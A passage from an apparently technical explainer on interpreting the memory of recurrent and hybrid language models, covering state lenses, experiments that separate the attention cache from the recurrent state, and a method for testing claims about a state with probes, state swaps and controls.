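A model may also not use information that can be decoded from its state. In Mamba-2, Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the strongest lens directions from the state at each position throughout the middle half of the network. The model still gave all 37 answers it had previously got right. It therefore didn't need the removed directions for these answers, though copies of the information may have remained in the residual stream or in directions that the lens didn't select.

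Conversely, a layer may use information that the lens can't read, because the lens detects only single words and averages over many texts. Failing to find a plan with a lens is therefore weak evidence that the state contains none.

### The part of a hybrid's memory outside the state

In a hybrid model, a state lens also misses everything in the key-value cache, which can be many times larger than the state in a long text. Wang and Reid read Nemotron's residual stream and Mamba states but not its cache, and they call the combined reading incomplete for this reason.

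The attention cache and the recurrent state serve different functions, so it matters which one is missing. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, which has Gated DeltaNet layers, and Falcon-H1-3B, which has Mamba layers. They ran each model on a context, kept only the cache or only the recurrent state, and then asked it a question.

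With only the cache, the models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their normal accuracy at looking up values and list items, but with only the state, accuracy fell to zero, even for short lists. When instructed to answer in a particular language, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy with only the state and about 1 per cent with only the cache. When told "Answer only in French", a model with only the cache could name French as the requested language but still replied to a greeting in English.

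The state also kept a rough record of word lists. When a list contained "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the state often wrongly confirmed that "sleep" had been on the list. They made the same mistake with "sunlight" after reading "sunflower" and "moonlight", but rarely when only one half of the word had appeared.

Resetting one store creates a combination of cache and state that did not occur in training, which could cause some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore combined the cache from one context with the state from another. The two contexts contained different values and instructions to answer in different languages. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the answer gave the value from the cache's context in the language specified in the state's context. This is strong evidence that the cache and the state have different roles in these two models on simple tasks.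 Recurrent states can still store facts, since purely recurrent models recall some.

An auditor who read only the state of such a hybrid could miss a fact the model was about to repeat. Reading only the cache could lead the auditor to assume wrongly that the model would follow an instruction found there. Hybrids also have the convolution buffer. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026), a study of moving conversations between different models, treats this buffer as a separate part of the memory and tests its role by setting only the buffer to zero.

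### How to test a claim about a state

Suppose we want to know whether a recurrent model still stores which city Anna lives in, and whether it uses this information. We can write pairs of transcripts in which one says "Anna lives in Rome", the other says "Anna lives in Cairo", and both continue with the same 2,000 tokens. Each transcript ends by asking which country Anna lives in, so the right answers are "Italy" and "Egypt".

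We start by replaying the transcript, which gives us the state, the convolution buffer and the residual stream at every position we want to study. The replay's next-token probabilities should match any that the server saved.

We then train probes for the city on both the state and the residual stream, at several distances from the sentence about Anna. We reduce both to the same number of coordinates to make the comparison fairer. The test texts should use new names and sentence patterns, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising a template. Probes trained on shuffled labels should perform at chance on these texts, and if they don't, the experiment is leaking label information. A network with random weights is another useful control, because even an untrained recurrent network retains some information about its input.

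Swapping states between two transcripts tests whether the model uses the information in the state. In a purely recurrent model, swapping every layer's state and convolution buffer just before the question must produce exactly the other transcript's answer, because nothing else carries information from the earlier text. This checks the software but doesn't show where the state stores the city. To find that, we need to swap the state of one layer or a few heads at a time. In a hybrid model, we also need to swap the state and the attention cache separately.

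A successful swap should produce a specific new answer. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that reuse their layers, checks whether predictions move in the direction the inserted content implies. In our example, the answer should change from "Italy" to "Egypt". If it changes to "Cairo", the edit may only have made that word more likely, as with "Newton". If it changes to something unrelated, the edit has probably just damaged the state.

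The test is even better if neither original run would give the expected answer. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) uses such transplants and compares each result with the model's own answer to a text containing the same combination of facts. The two matched in 1,920 of 2,048 cases. We could do the same by asking for the country in one transcript and the language in the other. The original runs would give "Italy" and "Arabic", but moving only Cairo into the transcript that asks for the country should give "Egypt".

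Swaps need their own controls. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) includes a sham edit, which follows the same procedure without moving the content of interest, and a transplant of the whole donor cache. Random changes of the same size show how much disruption any edit causes. States from unrelated texts are also useful, but the results can be hard to interpret. In *LatentPort* (2026), a hybrid that received the wrong document's memory predicted the text worse than one that received no memory. The right memory therefore contained information about the document, but the researchers exchanged the recurrent state, cache and convolution buffer together, so the result doesn't show which part held it.

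Finally, the probes need a text-only baseline, as in the proposed test of whether forgetting hides behaviour. A text-only predictor will easily find Anna's city because it is in the text, so the useful comparison is how well the probes and the text-only predictor each predict whether the model will still answer "Egypt" after 2,000 more tokens.
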